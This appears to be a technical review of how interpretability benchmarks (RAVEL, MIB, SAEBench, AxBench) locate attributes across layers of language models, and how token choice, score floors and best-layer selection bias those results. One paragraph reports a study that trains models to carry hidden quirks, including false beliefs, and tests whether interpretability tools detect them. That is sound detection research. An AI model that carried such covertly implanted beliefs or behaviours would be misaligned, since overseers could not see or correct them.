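Reconstruction quality is also difficult to compare across layers. The Bloom SAE's squared error on country prompts rose from about 400 at layer 0 to about 850,000 at layer 11, but at layer 11 the model still answered every question correctly. No attention step remains after that layer to read the city's vector, so even a useless reconstruction would not affect the answer. At layer 10, where one attention step remains, the same SAE preserved 23% of the country answers and 3% of the continent answers. By then, the model has probably moved most of the information it needs from the city token. If so, the distorted vector caused errors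 by disrupting attention rather than by removing facts about the city.

### Suites that cover every layer

Gemma Scope, a public suite of SAEs, covers every layer of Gemma-2 2B. Mueller and colleagues used it in MIB, along with Llama Scope for Llama-3.1 8B, and trained masks over the features in the same way as over neurons. These are the scores for cities, with the mean over layers first and the best layer second:

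| Model | Features | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | Neurons | 66 / 71 | 53 / 65 | 54 / 58 |
| Gemma-2 2B | SAE | 64 / 72 | 49 / 56 | 53 / 59 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Neurons | 68 / 80 | 53 / 59 | 58 / 64 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | SAE | 64 / 72 | 50 / 57 | 55 / 57 |

The SAE features averaged 1 to 4 points below the neurons. At the best layer in Gemma, they scored a point higher for continent and language but 9 points lower for country. This supports Mueller and colleagues' conclusion that SAE features are no better than neurons. The results don't show that SAEs are much worse on cities, because neither method scored far above 50 for country, which is about what an exchange that does nothing would score.

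The multiple-choice task gives a clearer sign of a fault in the dictionary. At the best layer in Gemma, replacing the whole vector transferred the answer letter in 100% of cases, but using the SAE transferred it in only 90%. If the SAE reconstructed the vector perfectly, a mask that selected every feature would have the same effect as replacing the whole vector. The 10-point gap must therefore come from the reconstruction or the training of the mask, not from how Gemma represents the letter. In Llama the SAE reached 99%, so the loss is avoidable.

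### What SAEBench measures, and where

Most of the evidence in SAEBench comes from one layer per model. Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs, each with about 4,000 to 65,000 features, at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B (relative depth 0.46) and layer 8 of the 12-layer Pythia-160M (0.67). They also evaluated Gemma Scope SAEs with up to a million features at three layers each of Gemma-2-2B (5, 12 and 19) and the 42-layer Gemma-2-9B (9, 20 and 31). In both models, these layers are at relative depths of about 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7.

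Their RAVEL test covers country, continent and language for cities, and country of birth, field and gender for Nobel laureates. As in the original benchmark, they keep only the entities and templates the model knows best (here 500 and 90) and make the exchange at the last entity token. They train the mask on 7,000 examples, half requiring the answer to change and half requiring it to stay the same, and test it on another 3,000. A supervised combination of MDAS and masking scored 0.87, which they treat as the level an SAE could aim for.

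The SAE's design clearly affected RAVEL scores. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow features at the same time, scored best at ordinary levels of sparsity, although they reconstructed the vectors slightly less accurately than some other designs. Scores were also higher for SAEs with more than 400 active features per token, well above the 20 to 200 that researchers normally use. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a strict limit on active features forces the SAE to combine several concepts in one feature.

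SAEBench doesn't report how RAVEL scores vary by layer, but two of its other tests show a trend in the Gemma Scope SAEs. One trains a probe on the single feature that best distinguishes texts with some property, such as positive sentiment. These probes did better at later layers. The other forces features related to dangerous biology to negative values, to make the model fail questions on that subject while staying accurate on unrelated ones. This worked best at earlier layers and hardly at all at layer 19 of the smaller model and layer 31 of the larger one. So a concept can become easier to read from one feature at layers where changing such features has little effect. By then, the model may have already passed the information on to later tokens.

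The same problem affected the design of another test, which measures whether a feature for "starts with S" is active on every word that starts with S. An earlier version checked whether removing features changed the model's spelling answers. It worked only in early and middle layers, because the effect always disappears once the information has moved to the final token. Karvonen and colleagues replaced it with a comparison between the features and a probe's direction, which works at any depth but no longer tests whether the model uses the feature.

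### Steering at two depths

Steering is a looser test than RAVEL. The researcher pushes the model's vectors along a feature's direction and checks whether the text takes up the concept, without checking whether related attributes stay the same. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared SAEs with other steering methods at layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B. For each layer they sampled 500 concepts from the published labels of that layer's Gemma Scope features. Another language model rated each response from 0 to 2 on its use of the concept, its relevance to the instruction and its fluency, and the score is the harmonic mean of the three:

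| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| ReFT-r1 (a trained direction) | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |

The difference in means is the average vector for texts with the concept minus the average for texts without it. It beat the SAE at all four layers, though only narrowly at the later ones. All three methods that change the model's vectors did worse at the later layer of each model. The concepts also differed between layers, but harder concepts are unlikely to explain the drop, because prompting doesn't depend on a layer and its scores barely changed or rose slightly.

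The SAEs' poor results were partly due to their labels. Wu and colleagues also tested how well each method could tell texts with a concept from texts without it, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The SAE features scored 0.63 to 0.76 when chosen by their published labels, and 0.91 to 0.92 when chosen using labelled example texts. The dictionaries therefore contained suitable features, although simply counting words did about as well. Choosing features with examples did not improve steering, where those features averaged 0.157, against 0.165 for features chosen by label.

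Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, dispute the result using a different way of labelling features. They matched features to the tags users gave to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, kept at most 50 of the best matches per forum and chose a steering strength for each. At layers 17 and 32 of Gemma-2-9B, the features for several forums scored close to what AxBench reports for LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, but below prompting. They tuned the procedure only on layer 32, so its success at layer 17 is evidence that it isn't specific to that layer.

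AxBench starts from a list of 500 concepts and tests how well each can be steered, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen looked for features that match a tag especially well. Their tags were also easier to steer with, since prompting did better on them too. Jørgensen and Hansen showed that some SAE features have strong, predictable effects, but not that a dictionary will contain a good feature for any attribute a researcher chooses.

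### Following a feature from layer to layer

Training a separate sparse autoencoder at each layer does not show whether a "France" feature at layer 5 is the same as one at layer 6. The simplest way to match features is to compare the directions they add to the residual stream using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. The residual stream carries earlier contributions forward, so neighbouring layers should share many directions. This method misses a match if a later layer rewrites the concept along a new direction. Comparing the texts that activate each feature would catch that case, but it could also match "France" with "French language", because many of the same texts activate both.

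A feature without a match is not necessarily new. SAEs trained on the same data learn different features, according to the title of a 2026 paper by Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose that Jørgensen and Hansen cite. Some features would then fail to match even between two dictionaries for the same layer. A sensible baseline is to train two SAEs on one layer, match their features, and count only the additional mismatches between layers as evidence of change.

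A crosscoder avoids matching by learning one dictionary for several layers together. It reads the vectors from all of them to compute a single set of activations, and each feature has a separate direction for every layer:

z = ReLU(Σₗ Eₗhₗ + b)

ĥₗ = Dₗz + cₗ

The crosscoder's loss adds up the reconstruction errors over all layers, plus a penalty on activity. Suppose that the "France" feature's direction is near zero in length up to layer 7, is long from layer 8 to layer 20, and then shrinks again. This would suggest that the feature appears at layer 8 and lasts for 13 layers. But because the activation can depend on every layer, a feature that the crosscoder detects at layer 20 may get a direction at layer 8 merely because something there correlates with it. Residual vectors also tend to grow with depth, so later layers dominate the loss unless researchers rescale the vectors.

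A transcoder addresses a different question, namely what a feed-forward layer adds. It reads the layer's input x and learns to predict its output through a sparse set of features:

loss = ‖FF(x) − (Dz + c)‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

If layer 8 adds the continent to the vector at "Paris" and no later layer changes it, SAEs at layers 8 to 20 could all have a continent feature, but only the transcoder at layer 8 should have a feature that writes it. Transcoders are therefore better suited to finding the layer where a feature originates, and crosscoders are better suited to finding how many layers it lasts. But a transcoder for a feed-forward layer would miss a feature that attention brought in from another token.

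The layer-by-layer benchmarks do not follow individual features, so they offer only indirect evidence of how many layers a feature persists for. In GPT-2 small, DAS scored about 95 at the city token through the first seven layers and then declined, so the country and continent remained usable there for more than half of the model's depth. This measures how many layers the model relies on the attributes at that token, but their directions may have changed across those layers. Single-feature probes work better in Gemma's later layers, which could mean that new concept features appear with depth, or that existing ones become stronger or easier for an SAE to recover.

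An attribute that a model builds up over several layers can look poorly isolated at each of them. Suppose that layers 8, 9 and 10 each use the city's identity to add one unit of "France" to the vector at "Paris". Exchanging the country feature after layer 8 replaces one unit with "Japan", but layers 9 and 10 still add two units of "France" because the city's identity is unchanged. Exchanging it after layer 10 replaces all three units, but attention may already have carried "France" to later tokens. Cause is low in both cases. Exchanging the city's identity as well would raise Cause, but it would also change the language and lower Iso. Hochman and colleagues found that retrieving a fact in Llama 3.1 8B took about five layers on average, so this kind of gradual build-up is plausible. Exchanging a crosscoder feature at all three layers at once would test the explanation directly.

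### Is the model or the dictionary at fault?

Running a supervised method at the same site helps show whether a poor SAE score reflects the SAE or the model. In GPT-2 small, distributed alignment search (DAS) scored 94 to 96, while the best SAE scored 70 to 73. Chaudhary and Geiger conclude that the model has separate linear subspaces for country and continent and that the SAEs fail to capture them. The gap is good evidence that the SAEs miss something, but weaker evidence that the model keeps the two attributes separate. DAS was tested on new pairs of the same 40 cities, and with 768 entries in each vector, it could easily find a subspace that works only for those cities. In RAVEL, country features from early layers of Llama2-7B did not carry over to unseen cities. The worked examples in the GPT-2 test also reveal the requested attribute before the city's name, which may have made the attributes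 easier to separate.

SAEs can be expected to fail on country and continent because their training penalizes activity, which discourages redundant features from activating together. Every city in India is in Asia, so an SAE can reduce its loss by including the direction for Asia in its "India" feature and keeping its "Asia" feature inactive on Indian cities. Karvonen and colleagues call this feature absorption. Exchanging the "Asia" feature then has no effect on Mumbai, while exchanging "India" changes both attributes, even if the model itself keeps them separate. Absorption generally became worse in larger dictionaries, although Matryoshka SAEs were only slightly affected.

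The comparison is less conclusive in larger models. For country in Llama-3.1 8B, the best-layer score was 57 with SAE features and 64 with DAS. The version of DAS trained with tanh in the BlackboxNLP competition reached 79 on the same task, so plain DAS had also missed much of the separation. The small gap between the first two scores therefore doesn't show that the dictionary accounts for little of the shortfall from 100. A low SAE score can be attributed to the dictionary if a supervised method scores high on unseen cities, but not if both methods score low.

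At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, RAVEL scores varied with the SAE's design and number of active features even though the model stayed the same, so at least part of the weak isolation there must come from the SAEs. DAS performs worse after the first seven layers of GPT-2 small for a different reason. The model has begun to move the city's attributes to other tokens, and a better SAE at the city token could not recover them.

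## Whether benchmark design favours particular layers

In GPT-2 small, DAS scores fall after the first seven layers partly because the researchers swapped in new values only at the city's name. If they had also tried later tokens, the decline might have started later or not appeared at all. Every depth curve depends on the researchers' choice of token, layers, score, prompts that supply the new values, rule for reporting a best layer, and tool. Some of these choices necessarily favour particular layers, while for others there is only a plausible reason to think they do.

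### The token where the exchange happens

In RAVEL, Huang and colleagues make every exchange at the last token of the entity's name. They call this a simplification to establish baseline results, and they expect the best methods to use other tokens too, such as the rest of the name.

The simplification limits how well upper layers can score. Let p be the share of prompts for which the answer still depends on the vector at the city's name. As attention carries the city's attributes to later tokens, p falls. Suppose that the model makes no errors and that the two cities have no attribute values in common. Two idealised exchanges would then score as follows (Cause / Iso / Disentangle):

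| p | Full replacement | Perfect country feature |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 / 0 / 50 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| 50% | 50 / 50 / 50 | 50 / 100 / 75 |
| 0% | 0 / 100 / 50 | 0 / 100 / 50 |

Even a perfect feature can't score above 50(1 + p), where p is expressed as a fraction. At the last layer p is zero, so every method scores 50 there, however well the model separates the attributes at other tokens. Iso also rises as p falls, even for full replacement, which doesn't isolate any attribute. A high Iso score in an upper layer is therefore evidence of separation only if Cause is also high.

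This bias is certain at the last layer, where no attention step remains, but how early it begins depends on the model. At layer 15 of 32 in Llama3-8B, HyperDAS still made most of its changes on the city's name, but by layer 29 it often made them on punctuation.

In MIB, Mueller and colleagues reduce the problem by also trying the last token of the prompt and keeping the higher score at each layer. However, this introduces a bias towards the top of the model, because replacing the whole vector at the last token of the last layer replaces the prediction itself. In the multiple-choice tasks, that is also the correct result of exchanging the answer letter, so Mueller and colleagues describe success there as "logically guaranteed". These are the scores for the answer letter in Gemma-2 2B, on school science questions:

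| Method | Mean over layers | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 88 | 94 |
| Masking over neurons | 82 | 99 |
| Masking over principal components | 78 | 98 |
| Masking over SAE features | 70 | 89 |
| Full replacement | 63 | 100 |

Full replacement has the lowest mean score but the highest best-layer score, so the best-layer column is useless for comparing methods on this variable. A reader relying on that column would also conclude that the letter is easiest to isolate in the last layer.

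MIB's city prompts mostly avoid this problem. The second prompt either asks for a different attribute or is a sentence from Wikipedia, so its final vector usually doesn't contain the expected answer. But keeping the higher score at each layer still joins the two tokens' curves into one. If a method scores best at the city's name up to layer 14 and at the last token after that, a rise at layer 15 reflects a change of token as well as a change of depth. Mueller and colleagues avoid this for the country attribute in Gemma by plotting the tokens separately.

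### Which layers RAVEL tested

The RAVEL paper describes its choice of layers in two ways. In the main text, Huang and colleagues say they evaluated each method at every layer and reported the highest test score. In the appendix, they say they chose layer 16 for city attributes and layer 7 for the other four entity types. Both could be true if a search over all 32 layers led them to layers 16 and 7.

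However, the published scores are hard to reconcile with a search of every layer for every method. After layer 32, an exchange at the entity's name can't affect the answer. Iso there equals the model's ordinary accuracy, which averages 95.4% over the five entity types, and Cause can't be negative, so any method should score at least 95.4 / 2 = 47.7 at that layer. But the published scores are 40.5 for full replacement and 39.5 for PCA, which are too low to be the highest over all layers. Huang and colleagues' main results for these two methods probably come from the fixed layers in the appendix, or at least from a search that left out the top of the model. Confirming which layers were run would require the code that produced the scores.

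Entity types are harder to compare when they are tested at different layers. In Llama2-7B, MDAS scored 73.4 on cities at layer 16 (relative depth 0.5) and averaged 56.8 on the other four types at layer 7 (relative depth 0.22). The model may separate the attributes of cities better, or layer 7 may be too early for the other types. The second explanation has some support, since MDAS did far better on verbs between layers 10 and 15 of Llama3-8B than at layer 7 of Llama2-7B, though the models differ.

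The choice of layer could also favour one method over another. MDAS separated the country attribute best at layer 16, the layer at which RAVEL scored every method on cities. A method that peaks at layer 12 would have scored below its best. This bias is plausible, but showing it would require scores for each method across layers.

### A floor near 50

The minimum of 47.7 is a consequence of how RAVEL defines its score. Huang and colleagues don't publish a floor, but their definitions imply one. Let a be the model's ordinary accuracy, and let s be the average share of pairs in which both entities have the same value for an attribute. The two simplest exchanges then score approximately:

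| Exchange | Cause | Iso | Disentangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has no effect | as | a | a(1 + s)/2 |
| Transfers every attribute | a | as | a(1 + s)/2 |

If s is close to zero and a is close to one, both score about 50. For cities, a is 0.971, so this floor is about 48.6 and a perfect method would score about 97. MDAS scores 73.4, roughly halfway between the two. Over all five entity types, it scores 60.1, about a quarter of the way from the floor to a perfect score.

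The floor of 50 also makes differences between methods look smaller. On cities, DAS scored 62.1 and the SAE 52.8, so DAS appears to be about a fifth better. Measured from the floor, their scores are 12.1 and 2.8, a ratio of more than four to one.

A score can fall below the floor if an exchange damages the answer. Suppose a share q of answers match the source's value, a share r match the base's value, and the remaining share w match neither. If these shares are the same for every attribute, Cause is q and Iso is r, and the Disentangle score is (q + r)/2 = (1 − w)/2. The score of 40.5 for full replacement then implies that w is 19%, and the score of 39.5 for PCA implies 21%. The model's ordinary errors account for only about 5 of these percentage points. Some of the rest may come from names with several tokens. The exchange replaces only the last token's vector, so the model might receive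 the end of one city's name after the start of another's.

This could distort a depth curve. A crude method might score 40 in layers where its exchanges confuse the model and 48 in upper layers where they have no effect. The curve would rise by eight points with depth even though the model had not separated anything. The floor follows from arithmetic, but this pattern is only plausible, because RAVEL's main results report a single score for full replacement.

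Attributes with few possible values have a higher floor, because two entities more often share a value. In MIB, full replacement at its best layer in Gemma scored 62 for continent and 57 for country. If those scores roughly estimate the floors, DAS achieved 61% of the possible gain above the floor for continent (from 62 to 85) and 23% for country (from 57 to 67). The difference in floors therefore explains only a small part of why continent looked easier to isolate.

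### Prompts that change two things at once

The second prompt in an exchange usually differs from the first in more than the target variable. Mueller and colleagues write that the second prompt largely defines the task. For example, if it replaces a person's name with a random name, the experiment tests how the model chooses the correct name over a random one, which is narrower than testing how it produces the name at all.

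MIB's addition task shows how this can create a false location. The proposed algorithm adds the ones digits, records whether there is a carry, and uses the carry to compute the tens digit. Mueller and colleagues looked for the carry in Llama-3.1 8B with two kinds of prompt pair. In the first kind, the second prompt reverses the carry but keeps the tens digits of the numbers being added. For example, 17 + 75 has a carry and 11 + 71 does not. In the second kind, the second prompt is random, as when 30 + 47 is paired with 17 + 25. The following table gives the answers that two different features would produce:

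| Feature copied from the second prompt | 17 + 75, with 11 + 71 | 17 + 25, with 30 + 47 |
|---|---|---|
| The carry | 82 | 32 |
| The tens digit of the answer | 82 | 72 |

The random pair can distinguish the two features, but the designed pair can't, because removing the carry from 17 + 75 lowers the tens digit of the sum to 8, the same as in 11 + 71.

The carry seemed to appear at the last token in Llama's middle layers with the designed pairs, but the method failed completely with random pairs. Mueller and colleagues conclude that the middle-layer signal was probably the tens digit of the answer. The model may have no carry variable, or may represent it in a way that a linear method can't find.

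The tens digit depends on the carry, so a model that followed the algorithm would compute the tens digit in a later layer. With designed pairs, a method looking for the carry could find the tens digit instead, making the carry seem to arise deeper in the model than it does. More generally, a benchmark with correlated variables favours the layers that hold whichever variable the method found.

Combining the two kinds of pair in one score hides the problem. At its best layer in Llama, DAS scored 65 for the carry. An exchange with no effect would score about 25, because it would be right for about half of the random pairs and none of the designed ones. The DAS score is well above that, but it doesn't establish that DAS found the carry.

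RAVEL has a partial safeguard against this, because a feature that contains a city's whole identity scores low on Iso. The safeguard is weaker when two attributes usually change together. For country and language, a more demanding test would use pairs like London and Sydney. Replacing London's country feature with Sydney's would change the answer from the United Kingdom to Australia, but replacing a feature that contained only the language would leave it unchanged. Without separate results for such pairs, a layer could appear to contain a country feature when the feature found there is only closely correlated with country.

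### Choosing the best of many layers

Even if every layer were equally good, their measured scores would differ by chance, and the highest would be too high. For 32 independent scores with the same true value and normally distributed errors, the highest is expected to be 2.07 standard errors above the true value. If the true accuracy is P and there are n independent test examples, the expected excess is

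2.07 × √(P(1 − P)/n)

At 60% accuracy, it would be:

| Test examples | Standard error | Expected excess of the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.5 points | 3.2 points |
| 2,500 | 1.0 points | 2.0 points |
| 15,000 | 0.4 points | 0.8 points |

RAVEL's Entity split has about 15,000 test exchanges for cities, across six attributes. If they are evenly divided, each attribute has about 2,500, so the middle row is the most relevant to the country curve.

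Real scores are correlated because researchers usually test every layer on the same examples. An unusually easy test set therefore raises all 32 scores together without favouring any one layer. If the errors at any two layers have a correlation of ρ, the expected excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 would halve it.

Shared entities have the opposite effect. A quarter of RAVEL's 800 cities is 200, so 15,000 test exchanges use each base city about 75 times. If results for the same city have a correlation of r, the variance is 1 + (75 − 1)r times what it would be with independent examples. With r at 0.1, the standard error is almost three times as large, and the excess in the last row would rise from 0.8 to 2.4 points. Some of that extra error would again be common to all layers, because a city that is difficult at layer 10 is probably difficult at layer 11.

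A larger search increases the excess only slowly. MIB searches two tokens at each of Llama's 32 layers, and these 64 candidates raise the factor from 2.07 to about 2.3. But keeping the better of two tokens also raises the mean over layers. If both tokens were equally good and had independent errors, each layer's score, and therefore the mean, would be too high by 0.56 standard errors on average.

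Selecting the best-scoring layer favours the layers with the noisiest scores, whether they are early, middle or late. This effect is largest when scores are similar across layers, because the best layer may then be little more than a random choice. A clear peak is hardly affected. Training can also add noise beyond what the size of the test set accounts for, because researchers train a separate feature at each layer and another run might give a different one. Huang and colleagues report test scores from single runs.

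The usual remedy is to choose the layer on separate validation data and then report its test score. Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, measured how much difference this makes in models that learn from electrical recordings of brain activity (EEG) instead of text. They trained linear probes at several depths in six models and in untrained copies of those models, which gave 36 comparisons across three datasets.

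Choosing the layer on validation data instead of by test score lowered the reported peak by an average of 0.034, and by at most 0.191, on a scale from 0 to 1. In nine of the 36 comparisons, the intermediate layer chosen by test score beat the output layer, but the one chosen on validation data was worse than the output layer by more than 0.01. For one model on an Alzheimer's dataset, a lead of 0.006 became a deficit of 0.139. That test set had 159 recordings from only four people, so the recordings were far from independent.

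The figure of 0.034 combines inflation with the loss from choosing a worse layer on validation data. Jeon and colleagues subtract the test score of the layer chosen on validation data from the highest test score, so the difference can never be negative. The loss from choosing a worse layer could be large if the people in the validation set differ from those in the test set. The average also comes from much smaller test sets than RAVEL's, so it can't be used as a correction for language models.

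The intermediate layer kept its lead in 11 comparisons, and the lead reached 0.202 in one of them. But the untrained copy of that model had a similar curve, so that peak came from the architecture rather than training. A similar check would be useful for attribute benchmarks, but researchers would have to change RAVEL's task to run it on an untrained language model, which has learned no facts about cities.

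Choosing the highest of several noisy scores necessarily inflates the result. For attribute benchmarks, the calculations suggest that this inflation is a few points at most. That is enough to move the peak of a flat curve by several layers or reverse a close comparison between methods, but not to create a large rise in scores.

### Reference vectors and tools

Some methods score a model's components by how closely their outputs match a reference vector, and the choice of reference can affect which layers score highest. If the reference comes from the last layer, components whose outputs use that layer's coordinates will tend to look more important, as they do with vocabulary projection. A ranking of raw scores could also mostly reflect the fact that residual-stream vectors get larger with depth.

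*What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (Alam, 2026) examined a method meant to locate social bias in attention heads, the parallel units that make up each attention layer. The method collects answers to questions such as whether men or women are more trustworthy, and labels them fair or unfair. It then identifies heads whose outputs match a reference vector strongly in unfair answers but not in fair ones. An earlier study had reported that these heads were concentrated in late layers, but it had not fully specified the reference vector. Alam therefore tried two versions, one from the final layer and one matched to each head's own layer. He standardised the scores within each layer to avoid ranking layers by the size of their vectors.

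Alam tested eight combinations of model, reference and labelling method, and none showed the reported late concentration of bias-selective heads. In seven, the heads were earlier than they would be if spread evenly across the layers. With layer-matched references, their average position was layer 11.72 in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, compared with 13.5 for an even spread, and layer 13.67 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, compared with 15.5.

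The early concentration also depends on which reference is used, so it isn't a secure finding. Only two of the ten heads selected with one reference were also selected with the other. The failure to reproduce the original result may have other causes, since Alam used 60 questions where the original study used 2,516, compressed the models to four-bit precision, and labelled answers with rules instead of a language model. Alam's study is good evidence that the late-layer result isn't robust, but it doesn't show that the choice of reference created that result.

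Alam's experiments provide another example of correlated variables. In Qwen, the map of heads associated with unfairness had a correlation of −0.950 with a map based only on answer length, so the heads' scores at first seemed to reflect length. Alam then asked the same questions with prompts that called for longer or shorter answers. Length explained 1% of the variation in scores among the short answers, while the wording of the prompt explained 64% across all the prompts. Within a single prompt, the unfairness label almost always coincided with whether the answer named one of the social groups, so it was impossible to tell from the scores which of the two the heads responded to. A layer profile of "bias" could therefore show where the model processes group names or prompt style instead.

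Different tools may also give different results on the same model. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared four tools: steering, the logit lens, the Jacobian lens (a variant of the logit lens that corrects for changes in representation between layers) and activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal vectors). The researchers trained 61 models, with about a billion parameters each, to have a harmless quirk, such as a preference for Italian food or false beliefs about baking cakes. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, then tested how easily each tool could detect it.

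Which training methods produced the most detectable quirks depended on the tool. For example, one method mixed the quirk into the data for a later stage of the model's original training. The resulting models were among the hardest to interpret with activation oracles and steering in essentially every case, but not with the logit lens for the Italian-food quirk. The oracles' scores for the Italian-food models varied widely with the training method when the oracles read the difference between the altered model's vectors and the original's, but were roughly constant when they read only the altered model's vectors.

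These results concern models and training methods, so they are only indirect evidence about layers. Szablewski and colleagues took the highest score from two layers for the oracles and from three layers for the other tools, so we can't tell from a ranking of those scores whether the best layer changed with the tool. Choosing from three layers also gives a tool a slight advantage. If the layers are equally good and their errors are independent, the best of three scores will be too high by 0.85 standard errors on average, compared with 0.56 for the best of two. Agreement between tools can also depend on the layer. The Jacobian lens is equivalent to the logit lens at the last layer, so the two are guaranteed to agree if both do best there.

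The sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 small are more direct evidence that a tool can change a depth profile. Their scores moved in opposite directions from layer 1 to layer 5 of the same model.

### Could these biases explain RAVEL's rise?

For the country attribute in Llama2-7B, Iso rose from about 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16, where the Disentangle score was highest. That rise of about 30 points is much larger than the few points that choosing the best layer is likely to add. Noise could have moved the peak from layer 14 to layer 16, but it is a poor explanation for the rise. The appendix's choice of layer 16 does not explain it either, because the published curve also covers the other layers.

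The 50-point floor also cannot be the main cause. At layer 16, the MDAS feature for country had a Cause score of 65.6 and an Iso score of 82.7. These add up to 148, whereas an exchange that transferred nothing or everything would total only about 100. Changing the size of the subspace could raise one score and lower the other, but equal changes would leave the Disentangle score the same, and that score was higher at layer 16 than at layer 8.

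The choice of token is a more serious possibility, because Iso also rises once attention has moved the other attributes away from the city's name. RAVEL's results for plain DAS limit how large this effect can be. DAS is not trained to preserve other attributes, and when Huang and colleagues swapped the country feature it found, the other attributes kept their values in only 30.1% of cases. If that result comes from layer 16, as the appendix indicates, about 70% of the answers about other attributes still depended on the vector at the city's name.

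That is enough for a rough upper bound. Suppose that at layer 8 all the answers depended on this vector, and that MDAS preserved half of them. Suppose also that by layer 16 the MDAS feature was no more selective, but 30% of the answers no longer depended on the vector. Iso would then be

0.30 + 0.70 × 0.5 = 0.65

The choice of token could therefore explain at most about half of the rise to 0.8. The true share is probably smaller, because some of the 30.1% comes from pairs of cities with the same language or continent. In the Context split, the DAS feature for country left the other attributes unchanged in only 17.7% of cases, and the same calculation gives an Iso of 0.59.

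RAVEL's prompts suggest another explanation, which the published results can't rule out. Some prompts begin with worked examples that reveal the requested attribute before the new city's name appears. By layer 16, the model may have used these examples to prepare the language at the name in a form that the country exchange doesn't affect. Iso would then rise with depth because the model had prepared the one requested answer, even if it had not separated all of the city's attributes. Plotting Iso separately for prompts with and without worked examples would test this explanation, which would fail if Iso rose equally in both.

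The method used to locate features is the hardest factor to rule out, because the curve may partly reflect how hard it is to learn a country feature in early layers. HyperDAS and MDAS have similar peaks in Llama3-8B, so the curve is less likely to be an accident of one training method. But both methods learn linear subspaces from similar swaps of activations, so they could miss the same features in early layers.
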